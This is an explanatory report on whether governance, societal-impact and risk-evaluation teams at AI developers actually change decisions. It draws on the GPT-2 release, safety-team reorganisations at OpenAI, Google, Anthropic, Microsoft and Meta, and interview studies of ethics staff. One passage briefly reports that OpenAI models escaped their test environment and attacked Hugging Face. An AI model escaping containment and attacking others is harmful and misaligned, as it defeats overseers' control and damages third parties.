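# How much governance and societal-impact teams influence decisions at AI and technology companies

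## What these teams do and how their influence can be tested

AI developers and large technology companies employ people to study how their products affect society, write and apply internal safety rules, and advise on public policy. The companies usually present this work as a check on their own conduct. It may be, but a company can also pay for careful research on its products and publish it without letting it affect any decisions. It is hard to establish empirically whether these staff change which models the company sells, which customers it accepts, and which promises it makes and keeps, because most of the relevant conversations happen in private.

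It arises most sharply at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff in this area work in three kinds of team, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a clear example of each.

A societal-impact team studies or prepares for the effects of AI on people, work and institutions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team collects data on how people use Claude. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team published a study in February 2026 of when and why workers let AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) work entirely on their own.

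A governance team writes, applies or interprets the company's own rules on AI, or shapes its public policy positions. Anthropic's Public Policy team, whose expansion the company announced in March 2026 (eWeek, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*), is one example. Typical work includes drafting the company's response to a proposed law or revising its safety framework, the published rules that link dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. Such revisions can be important. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

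A risk-evaluation team has technical staff who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude to scan the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could work out by itself how to exploit the flaws it found.

Companies' organisation charts do not follow these distinctions. In March 2026 Anthropic put the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research together in a new Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark. OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, which the company disbanded in October 2024, was meant to think about policies for both the company and society at large, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). The distinctions still matter when weighing evidence of influence, because safety rules cover some findings more directly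 than others. A safety rule can refer directly to a tester's finding that a model can write working attack code, but an economist who finds that the same model may reduce hiring of junior staff usually has no such rule to invoke. So a case in which testers delayed a launch is weak evidence about whether economists could have done so.

### From training to launch

A strategic decision is a choice by senior leadership about releases, training runs, customers, commitments, or the allocation of staff and computing power. Releases are the most visible kind, and they come at the end of a long process. Engineers train a model on very large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Risk-evaluation staff, sometimes with outside testers, test the model for dangerous abilities. Engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and the testers try again. In the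 release review, a fixed internal procedure before launch, staff compare the findings with the safety framework. Leadership then decides whether to launch, to whom, and with what limits. At launch, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Practice differs between firms, but the company has already spent heavily on a finished model by the time it reaches review, so a team that first speaks up then has to argue against that investment.

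### Influence as a difference

Influence means a difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the team. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so any claim of influence rests on inference. Three tests make the inference more disciplined:

1. The team stated its position before the decision.
2. The decision moved towards that position.
3. Other motives do not suffice to explain the move.

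Documents can often show when a decision changed and in which direction, but the motives are much harder to establish. A delayed launch may reflect a team's objection, but could equally reflect legal worries, a shortage of computing power, a wish for good publicity, or a product that wasn't ready.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a governance team objects to 20 of a company's 100 planned launches, and leadership changes 15 of them. The company could accurately report a success rate of 75%. But suppose leadership would have changed 12 of those 15 anyway, because engineers had found the same fault or lawyers had raised it first. Without the team, leadership would have left the other 8 launches unchanged. The team changed the outcome for 3 of those 8, or 37.5%.

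More generally, if leadership would have changed *c* of the 15 anyway, the team's success rate in real disagreements is (15 − *c*) / (20 − *c*). The rate is 75% if *c* is 0, 67% if *c* is 5, 37.5% if *c* is 12, and zero if *c* is 15. An outsider who knows only that there were 20 objections and 15 changes therefore cannot tell a strong team from one with no influence.

The count can also understate a team's influence. Product managers learn what the reviewers will object to, and some fix the problem before anyone sees the plan. The launch is then counted among the 80 that drew no objections. By the definition above, the team still influenced the launch, possibly in the most valuable way.

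### Why the public record is skewed

In practice outsiders do not get even the raw tally. They get whichever cases somebody had a reason to disclose.

Successful advice mostly stays confidential. If a team persuades a manager to drop a feature, neither side gains much by announcing it, and staff may not be allowed to. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a commentary on the DeepLearning.AI site, said OpenAI made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

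Failures are more likely to become public, because people leave. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's readiness team, resigned as the company closed it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported his view that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was trying to build. In March 2025 he publicly criticized an OpenAI blog post on safety. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing that if he still worked there, he "would be asking why this blog post was written the way it was". If he had stayed, he might have raised the same objection internally, and the public might never have heard it.

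Companies, meanwhile, advertise their restraint. When a firm announces that it has held something back for safety, it also tells customers and recruits that it has something powerful and behaves well with it. Departures make teams look weaker than they are and announcements make them look stronger, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Suppose that in the example above two of the five defeats become public through resignations, and the company publicises four of the fifteen changes. An observer would count four wins in six, when the true figure is three in eight, and could not tell whether that count was too high or too low.

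### A trial of the tests: GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a useful case because the company wrote so much about the decision while making it. GPT-2 was a language model that wrote passable paragraphs by predicting one word after another, though it is very weak by present standards. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size.

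In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk.

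OpenAI did not say until May that it would release larger versions step by step. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance.

| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
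| August | 774 million | First version of the report on release strategies, template for a sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the August report that MIT Technology Review credited to OpenAI's policy team, describes the work between releases. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups, and conceded that it could say little about the last tier. Forum users had discussed misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people taking part showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the press coverage that followed OpenAI's own announcement.

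After long negotiations, OpenAI also signed up four outside research partners, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the standard terms, a partner had to report on its research every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI also spoke with groups building their own copies of GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI. He dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a retrospective from a Georgetown University research centre.

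Each scheduled step of the GPT-2 release went ahead, whether individual findings were worrying or reassuring. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a Cornell finding that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it generally more cautious, but in the same post it released the 774-million-parameter version. It added that a partner's findings, or malicious use, could still change its plan for the largest model. By November, Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI kept to its plan. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave two reasonable grounds for doing so. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and Cornell's readers rated the largest model only slightly more credible than the one already public (6.91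 out of 10, against 6.72).

Critics objected from the first week. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, had let journalists but not academics try the full model, and had set no date for releasing it. Vanya Cohen, who built an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for work so easy to copy, though perhaps useful as a precedent. Reactions in policy circles were mostly favourable, according to CSET. Cohen and Huyen were disputing whether the delay did any good, which is separate from whether a team influenced the decision, because a team can persuade its employer and still be wrong.

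The evidence from timing is weak for the February announcement, the stage that matters most. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Brundage both signed it, but so did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and it is unclear from the signatures who persuaded whom. The evidence is better for the later stages. Brundage is listed first on the May update, after being listed sixth of seven in February, and the update set out staged release and partner access before the August and November releases.

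The direction of the influence is easier to judge. Google had fully opened its own language model, BERT, less than six months earlier, and EFF described openness as the norm in the field. OpenAI was more cautious than that norm, and its policy staff defended the decision in public. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that people would find more good uses than bad for the model, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*.

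Two other serious motives remain. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI withheld the model to win sensational coverage. Publicity could explain the decision to withhold it in February, but it is a poor explanation for months of contract negotiation or for what happened in November. OpenAI then acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its staged plan anyway to give the field a complete test case. Keeping the model secret can have achieved very little by then. The remaining motive was to set a precedent, which Clark had told MIT Technology Review was the purpose of the exercise. This is the best evidence of policy staff's influence in the whole affair, and it concerns how OpenAI released the model more than whether it held the model back.

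OpenAI's charter suggests a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Nearly a year before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in the charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. If leadership already intended to publish less, the February decision may be like the 12 launches in the example that would have changed anyway.

Participants disagree about why OpenAI was cautious in releasing GPT-2. The company said in a 2025 blog post that it had believed human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and that it therefore had to treat the systems of the day with outsized caution. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, wrote in posts on X reported by Nolan that none of the caution rested on that belief, and that releasing the model in increments foreshadowed the approach OpenAI now recommends. OpenAI's account implies that a view held by many of its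 safety and policy staff made it more careful than the model warranted, while Brundage's implies that the staff were weighing this particular model's risks as they went. Both accounts date from six years after the release and come from parties with a stake in it.

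## Reporting lines, resources and reorganisations

Clark and Brundage could shape the GPT-2 release partly because they worked closely with the people who decided it. By October 2024 OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, according to Obsolete, and in a company of that size most researchers work far from the leaders who decide on launches. These researchers depend on their team's formal position in the company to learn what is planned and have their views considered.

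### What a team's position gives it

The most basic resource is access to unreleased models. A model in training exists only on the company's servers and keeps changing, so testers need someone in research to give them an account and tell them which version is likely to ship. A testing team within the research department can start early and will hear informally when the latest version behaves oddly. A team elsewhere has to wait for a handover and may test a version that the engineers have already replaced. Societal-impact researchers lose less by being outside the research department, because they mostly need records of how customers use models already on sale.

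A team also needs a place in the discussion when leadership considers a launch. Often its role is advisory, which means it has the right to be heard before a decision but can't stop it. Brundage's last title at OpenAI was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He said his advice was for the executives and the board. Few employees have such good access, but nobody was obliged to follow his advice.

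A team's budget at a frontier developer is largely computing power. Safety researchers run experiments on the same kind of chips that the company uses to train new models and serve paying customers, so they compete with other teams for almost every hour of computing time.

A team's manager matters most when the team disagrees with another, because the dispute goes up to the first manager the two teams share. According to Meyer, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team in 2024. A shared manager who has a revenue target or a launch date to meet has a stake in the outcome. If the only shared manager is the chief executive, most disputes will never get that far, because staff can't take every disagreement to the chief executive.

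The table lists the teams discussed below. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Company | Team | Size | Led by, or reporting to | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 by late 2022 | — | Microsoft moved most staff to product teams in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023 |
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | — | Meta split it up in September 2022 |
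| Meta | Responsible AI | — | — | Meta moved most staff to generative AI products in November 2023 |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | — | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | OpenAI folded it into wider research in May 2024 |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | — | Miles Brundage | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024; economists went to the chief economist |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | 7 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
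| OpenAI | Safety Systems | — | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | — | Subject leads, under Saachi Jain | Disputed: the Financial Times reported its end in July 2026, and OpenAI denies it |
| Google | AI responsibility | About 90 | DeepMind, then global affairs | Google announced the move in August 2026, for early September |
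| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute (three older teams) | About 30 at launch | Jack Clark | Anthropic formed it in March 2026 |

### OpenAI, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety and governance staff more often than any other company in the table. In 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which cites reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on controlling future AI more intelligent than humans, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models.

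When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, which was an unusually specific promise of resources. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by then, the team's share of the total could shrink as OpenAI added capacity, without the company breaking its promise. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes such a pledge and 400 units two years later. If the pledge means a standing share of machines, the team has 20 units, which is by then only 5% of the total. If it means a quantity of use spread over the four years, the team gets about 5 units in a typical year, a little over 1% of the later capacity.

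OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to Fortune reporting cited in Obsolete. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI merged the team into its wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI had planned a four-year effort, but it ended after ten months.

The unmet pledge is better evidence of the team's weak position than its closure is. Leadership had publicly accepted that the team needed computing power, then allocated the chips elsewhere while the team still existed and was led by a co-founder. Few internal teams can expect greater advantages than a public commitment from leadership and a co-founder in charge.

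Staff numbers fell in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 remained of some 30 people who had been working on AGI safety. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. His figures are an estimate by a former employee critical of the company, but they describe a loss that a reorganisation chart would not record, because a team can keep its name and reporting line while losing half the people who made it worth consulting.

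When AGI Readiness closed that October, its Economic Research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. OpenAI distributed the rest of the staff among existing teams, and Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

Brundage said he left OpenAI because he wanted to publish more freely and thought people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from industry. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on this, but the constraints had become too much for him. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. OpenAI offered to fund his outside work and give him computing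 credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence. He now directs an institute for verifying and evaluating AI, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

Others interpreted the departure less favourably. Obsolete quoted an observer who inferred that Brundage had stopped advising because he saw that the executives weren't listening. Meyer noted that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years, from testing methods and present-day governance to the distant question of superhuman AI, while OpenAI hired senior policy staff who had worked in government. Meyer speculated that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage didn't comment. Brundage's farewell message is some evidence against the bleaker interpretation, because in it he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the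 downsides of raising concerns.

The change may have helped the economists. Chatterji had been chief economist at the US Department of Commerce, and a company's chief economist can probably bring findings about jobs to senior leadership more easily than a sub-team of an advisory group can. The policy researchers fared worse. Rosie Campbell, who had worked there on tests for dangerous abilities and on rules for AI agents, left within weeks. She told colleagues that she couldn't see a place for herself to continue that kind of work, though she praised OpenAI for having supported it. Reassigning a team's members in this way keeps them employed, but it may leave nobody responsible for the questions they used to study.

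Mission Alignment, which took over some of Brundage's projects, was also short-lived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. The company confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist, and in July he told colleagues he was leaving. Any project that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment had therefore lost its team twice in about 16 months.

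### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research staff under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo that Zeff obtained for Wired. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese.

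Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster, its release cycles had shortened, and coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. In a statement, he said the merger would give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded safety into a structure under a research leader. This suggests that the first change was either reversed or didn't work.

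The dispute over Preparedness began a month later, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. No one appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, stayed on to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI called the change streamlining, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026).

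The timing made the report look worse. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models. The team's job was to foresee this kind of event.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and the company gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it called head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

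In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate dangers, and TNW noted that OpenAI did not contest this. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. For influence, the name matters less than who puts the separate findings together, because some dangers only show up in combination. A model might fall just short of a worrying level at both computer attacks and improving its own code, and still be dangerous because it can do a fair amount of both. TNW complained in its original article that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, Jain has it. She is two levels below the chief research officer, Chen, and reports through Glaese.

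### Google moves its evaluators the other way

While OpenAI was moving safety staff closer to its model builders, Google decided to move some of its own further away. In August 2026 it announced that it would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models, to its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Google had already changed DeepMind's leadership in August, making its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's senior vice president.

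*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that these staff include people who assess the risks of Gemini, such as chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Global affairs handles public policy and relations with governments, so a risk-evaluation team, in the sense used here, was moving into a department that lobbies.

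DIGITIMES reported worries inside the company that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, also raised a concern about access. The testers will now have to get their models from another part of the company. Their independence could suffer because a lobbyist who is telling legislators that a strict law is unnecessary will not welcome a colleague's report that Gemini gives useful help with a weapon. Even if the lobbyist suppresses nothing, asking for another round of checks or softer wording may be enough to compromise the team's independence.

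The new arrangement does have advantages, though. Global affairs does not build Gemini, so the testers' managers have no launch date of their own to protect. They also need accurate information, because a government that has been wrongly reassured about a model will be harder to reassure next time. Disagreements with the model builders would now have to be settled above DeepMind, by someone with wider responsibilities, although that helps only if the testers get the model early enough to raise objections.

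The move happened about a month ago, so it is too early to know whether the fears will prove correct. That will depend on practical matters, such as how many weeks before a launch the team first receives a Gemini model and whether the team keeps publishing.

### Anthropic's small teams under a co-founder

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, according to a December 2025 profile in The Verge, before Anthropic moved it into the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic describes it on its website as a technical research team that works closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams, which suggests that it relies on other teams to act on its findings.

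The Institute, which combines that team with two others, began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Early hires included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind. Clark took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Public Policy and other safety research teams, such as Alignment, stayed outside the Institute. Its 30 people are therefore not directly comparable to Google's 90, because the two companies group these functions differently.

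The three teams have a founder in charge, whom other executives can't easily ignore, but it is unclear whether he will advocate for them inside the company. Anthropic gave the Institute the goals of telling the world what the company learns about the challenges of powerful AI and working with outsiders on the risks. The Institute could do both well without affecting any launch. The Frontier Red Team has the most to gain or lose from this arrangement, because its findings about dangerous abilities are useful in release reviews and it now shares a department with economists and social scientists whose main audience is outside the company.

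### Independence or integration

OpenAI's merger and Google's transfer drew similar objections even though they moved staff in opposite directions. These objections are consistent, because a team risks being ignored if it is separate and outranked if it is embedded.

The argument for integration is mainly about time. If a separate team needs two weeks to obtain a new model and set up its tests, the delay is a nuisance in a six-month development cycle. But it takes up a third of a six-week cycle, and the engineers will have made most of the important choices before the first result arrives. TNW added that a central department can turn into a place where people file warnings without acting on them, because the people who write the assessments are not the ones closest to the models. It noted that many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Making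 the company's case, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

The argument for making safety teams independent of research is about who settles disagreements. In the newsletter commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, aidatumpoint objected that OpenAI's safety staff now answer to Glaese, who answers to Chen, the head of research. Chen is responsible for the faster training that, by his own account, has increased the demands on safety. If a safety researcher wants three more weeks and a model developer wants to go ahead, Glaese can settle the dispute without anyone outside research knowing about it, whether it was a routine technical judgement or the most important decision of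 the year.

The choice of shared boss matters. Glaese came to the job from alignment, and a vice president who understands the tests may delay a model more readily than a distant chief executive would. But this protection depends on her, and the organisation chart would look the same if OpenAI had given the post to someone whose reputation rested on shipping models.

Microsoft and Meta had faced the same question earlier, and both dispersed their staff. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features, had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them into product teams, leaving about seven. In a recording the press later obtained, an executive told the group that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid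 off the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had been adding responsible AI staff both there and in the product teams.

Meta had a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, who looked for possible harms in its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had split up the team. The company said most members would do similar work elsewhere, but did not guarantee them new jobs. In November 2023, according to The Information, Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most of the staff to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI.

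Both companies kept the rules or the intentions, but not the staff whose whole job was to raise awkward questions across many products. An ethicist inside a product team may well see a problem sooner, but the team's manager writes her performance review, and she has fewer colleagues who can confirm her concerns. Better ethics probably wasn't Microsoft's only aim, since the executive announcing the transfers spoke of pressure to ship in the recording.

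Companies can combine different designs. A tester could sit with the engineers and use their models every day, but send results to someone outside research, who would also write the tester's performance review. OpenAI's current structure offers closeness to engineers without a separate reporting line, while Google's new structure offers separation, and its staff fear losing the closeness. For a risk-evaluation team, losing early access to models is probably worse than losing independence, because the team can't test a model it doesn't have. For a societal-impact team, losing independence is more likely to be worse, because its work loses much of its value if a product manager can decide what it publishes.

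### What a closure proves

Companies close teams for different reasons, and the reason affects what we can conclude from a closure. Suppose four out of ten teams are influential, so an outsider would give any one of them a 40% chance of being influential.

- If the company closes half of each group to save money, it closes two influential teams and three others. Two in five is still 40%, so the closure has told the outsider nothing.
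- If managers protect the teams they rely on, they might close one of the four influential teams and four of the other six. The chance that a closed team had been influential falls to one in five, or 20%.
- If leadership gets rid of teams that stand in its way, it might close three of the four and two of the six. The chance then rises to three in five, or 60%.

Most commentary on these closures assumes the middle case, and occasionally the last. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, there is a fair amount of evidence that the changes to safety staff were part of a wider reorganisation. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at around the same time as the heads of safety and ethics, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). TNW reported that Altman had told staff to cut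 back on "side quests" and that OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video app. A company preparing to go public and closing products would probably have reorganised its safety staff whatever they had achieved. Leadership still had to decide that this part of the company could be streamlined, which is some evidence that it gave safety work a lower priority.

The 2024 closures are different because OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams each ended as their leaders left. OpenAI may have closed the teams because it had nobody to run them, or the leaders may have left because they expected the closures. Public statements don't settle which. Either way, both teams depended heavily on a few people's standing with senior leadership, which a successor could not inherit.

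When a team is closed, its budget and its place in launch discussions lapse unless another team receives them, and outsiders no longer have a named group to hold responsible when a warning goes unheeded. The closure is much weaker evidence about whether the company will be cautious. In early August, days after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's ability to carry out computer attacks. TNW observed that the team's framework had been built to support exactly that judgement. OpenAI has not said who made it. The specialists may have gone on doing their jobs under Jain. But OpenAI had just had to explain an attack by its own models on another company, so its executives may not have needed a safety team to tell them to slow down.

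## What studies of ethics staff and bank risk officers show

A reorganisation at one company has too many possible causes to prove much about whether its staff had influence, so some researchers have looked for patterns across many companies. Several groups interviewed people who do ethics work at technology firms and asked what happens when they object to something. Others studied banks, where risk officers also have to restrain profitable colleagues and published figures allow statistical tests.

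### Who took part in the interviews

The interview studies are small. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, drew on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees; ethics was part of the job for 15 of them. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, of whom 14 worked only on responsible AI and 11 volunteered on top of their jobs. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, including four machine-learning staff with no ethics role. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected 115 survey responses from ordinary software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

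Most of the ethics staff in these studies did governance work. Rakova and colleagues left out anyone whose job was purely research, so their findings are a poor guide to societal-impact teams. None of the four studies treats frontier developers as a separate group.

The samples are also skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who did talk may have been more frustrated than average, or freer to speak. The studies can therefore show how a recommendation fails, but not how often. They also rely on participants' own judgement of whether they changed anything, which outsiders can do little to check because, as Metcalf and colleagues observed, companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch.

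### Persuasion in place of authority

The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed seldom met open hostility, and mostly found product teams agreeable until their advice might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time, staff and money needed for fixes, and senior leaders set launch dates partly with investors in mind. Many teams consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when following their advice meant rushed work or a delay. Interviewees who had joined a project at the design stage reported better results.

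Few ethics staff could order a change, so they learned to persuade. One man in a trust and safety role found out beforehand who had the most influence in a product team so that he could get the right people into the meeting. A woman who had worked at several companies avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what might happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because they themselves were senior.

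These methods can work, but the influence belongs to individual staff members and is easy to lose. One intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. A reorganisation can also end relationships that ethics staff have spent a year building.

Product teams are harder to persuade without numbers, because they have targets for revenue and use and expect objections in the same form. The same intern worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. He had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw proof that concrete, and the company kept prioritising engagement. Engineers given software for checking fairness would ask what score they had to reach, often when there was no agreed answer.

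In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) found from 75 interviews that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and quantification. This gives risk-evaluation teams, whose tests produce scores, a further advantage over societal-impact researchers who rely on interviews.

How much an objection would cost the company also matters. Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by how much of the organisation's purpose they called into question:

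- A bug. One engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. After several prominent accidents the company was anxious about safety, and it investigated and found a data-entry error.
- A feature. An engineer suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand. Her company didn't pursue the idea and told her that nobody had asked for it.
- A whole product. A contractor had to build a model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain. No change to the code would have answered his objection.
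- The business itself. An engineer at a payday lender felt he couldn't usefully raise his concern at all, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

Concerns about entrenched goals were harder to resolve. So a team that wins nearly every argument about bugs and features could report that its employer adopts 90% of its recommendations, even if it has no effect on strategic decisions.

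Employees who object can also put themselves at risk. A man who had started the ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, without protection. Widder and colleagues found that money worries and insecure immigration status also limited what engineers felt able to do. A company may therefore hear fewer objections than its staff have, and mistake the silence for agreement.

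### Decoupling and how to recognise it

In organisational sociology, decoupling means that a formal structure exists on paper but does not guide practice. The idea comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt structures that outsiders expect of them, then shield their daily work from those structures. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who announces a reform but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

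Decoupling takes two forms. In the first, people ignore the policy, as when a company requires an ethics review before every launch but teams launch without one. In the second, people follow the policy but it has little effect, as when every team completes its review but the products come out much as they would have anyway. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that the second form had become more common because outsiders had come to treat an ignored policy as a moral failure. They expected the second form mostly where results are hard to measure, and Ali and colleagues think AI ethics fits that description well. When a company publishes the number of reviews it has completed, it offers evidence against only the first form.

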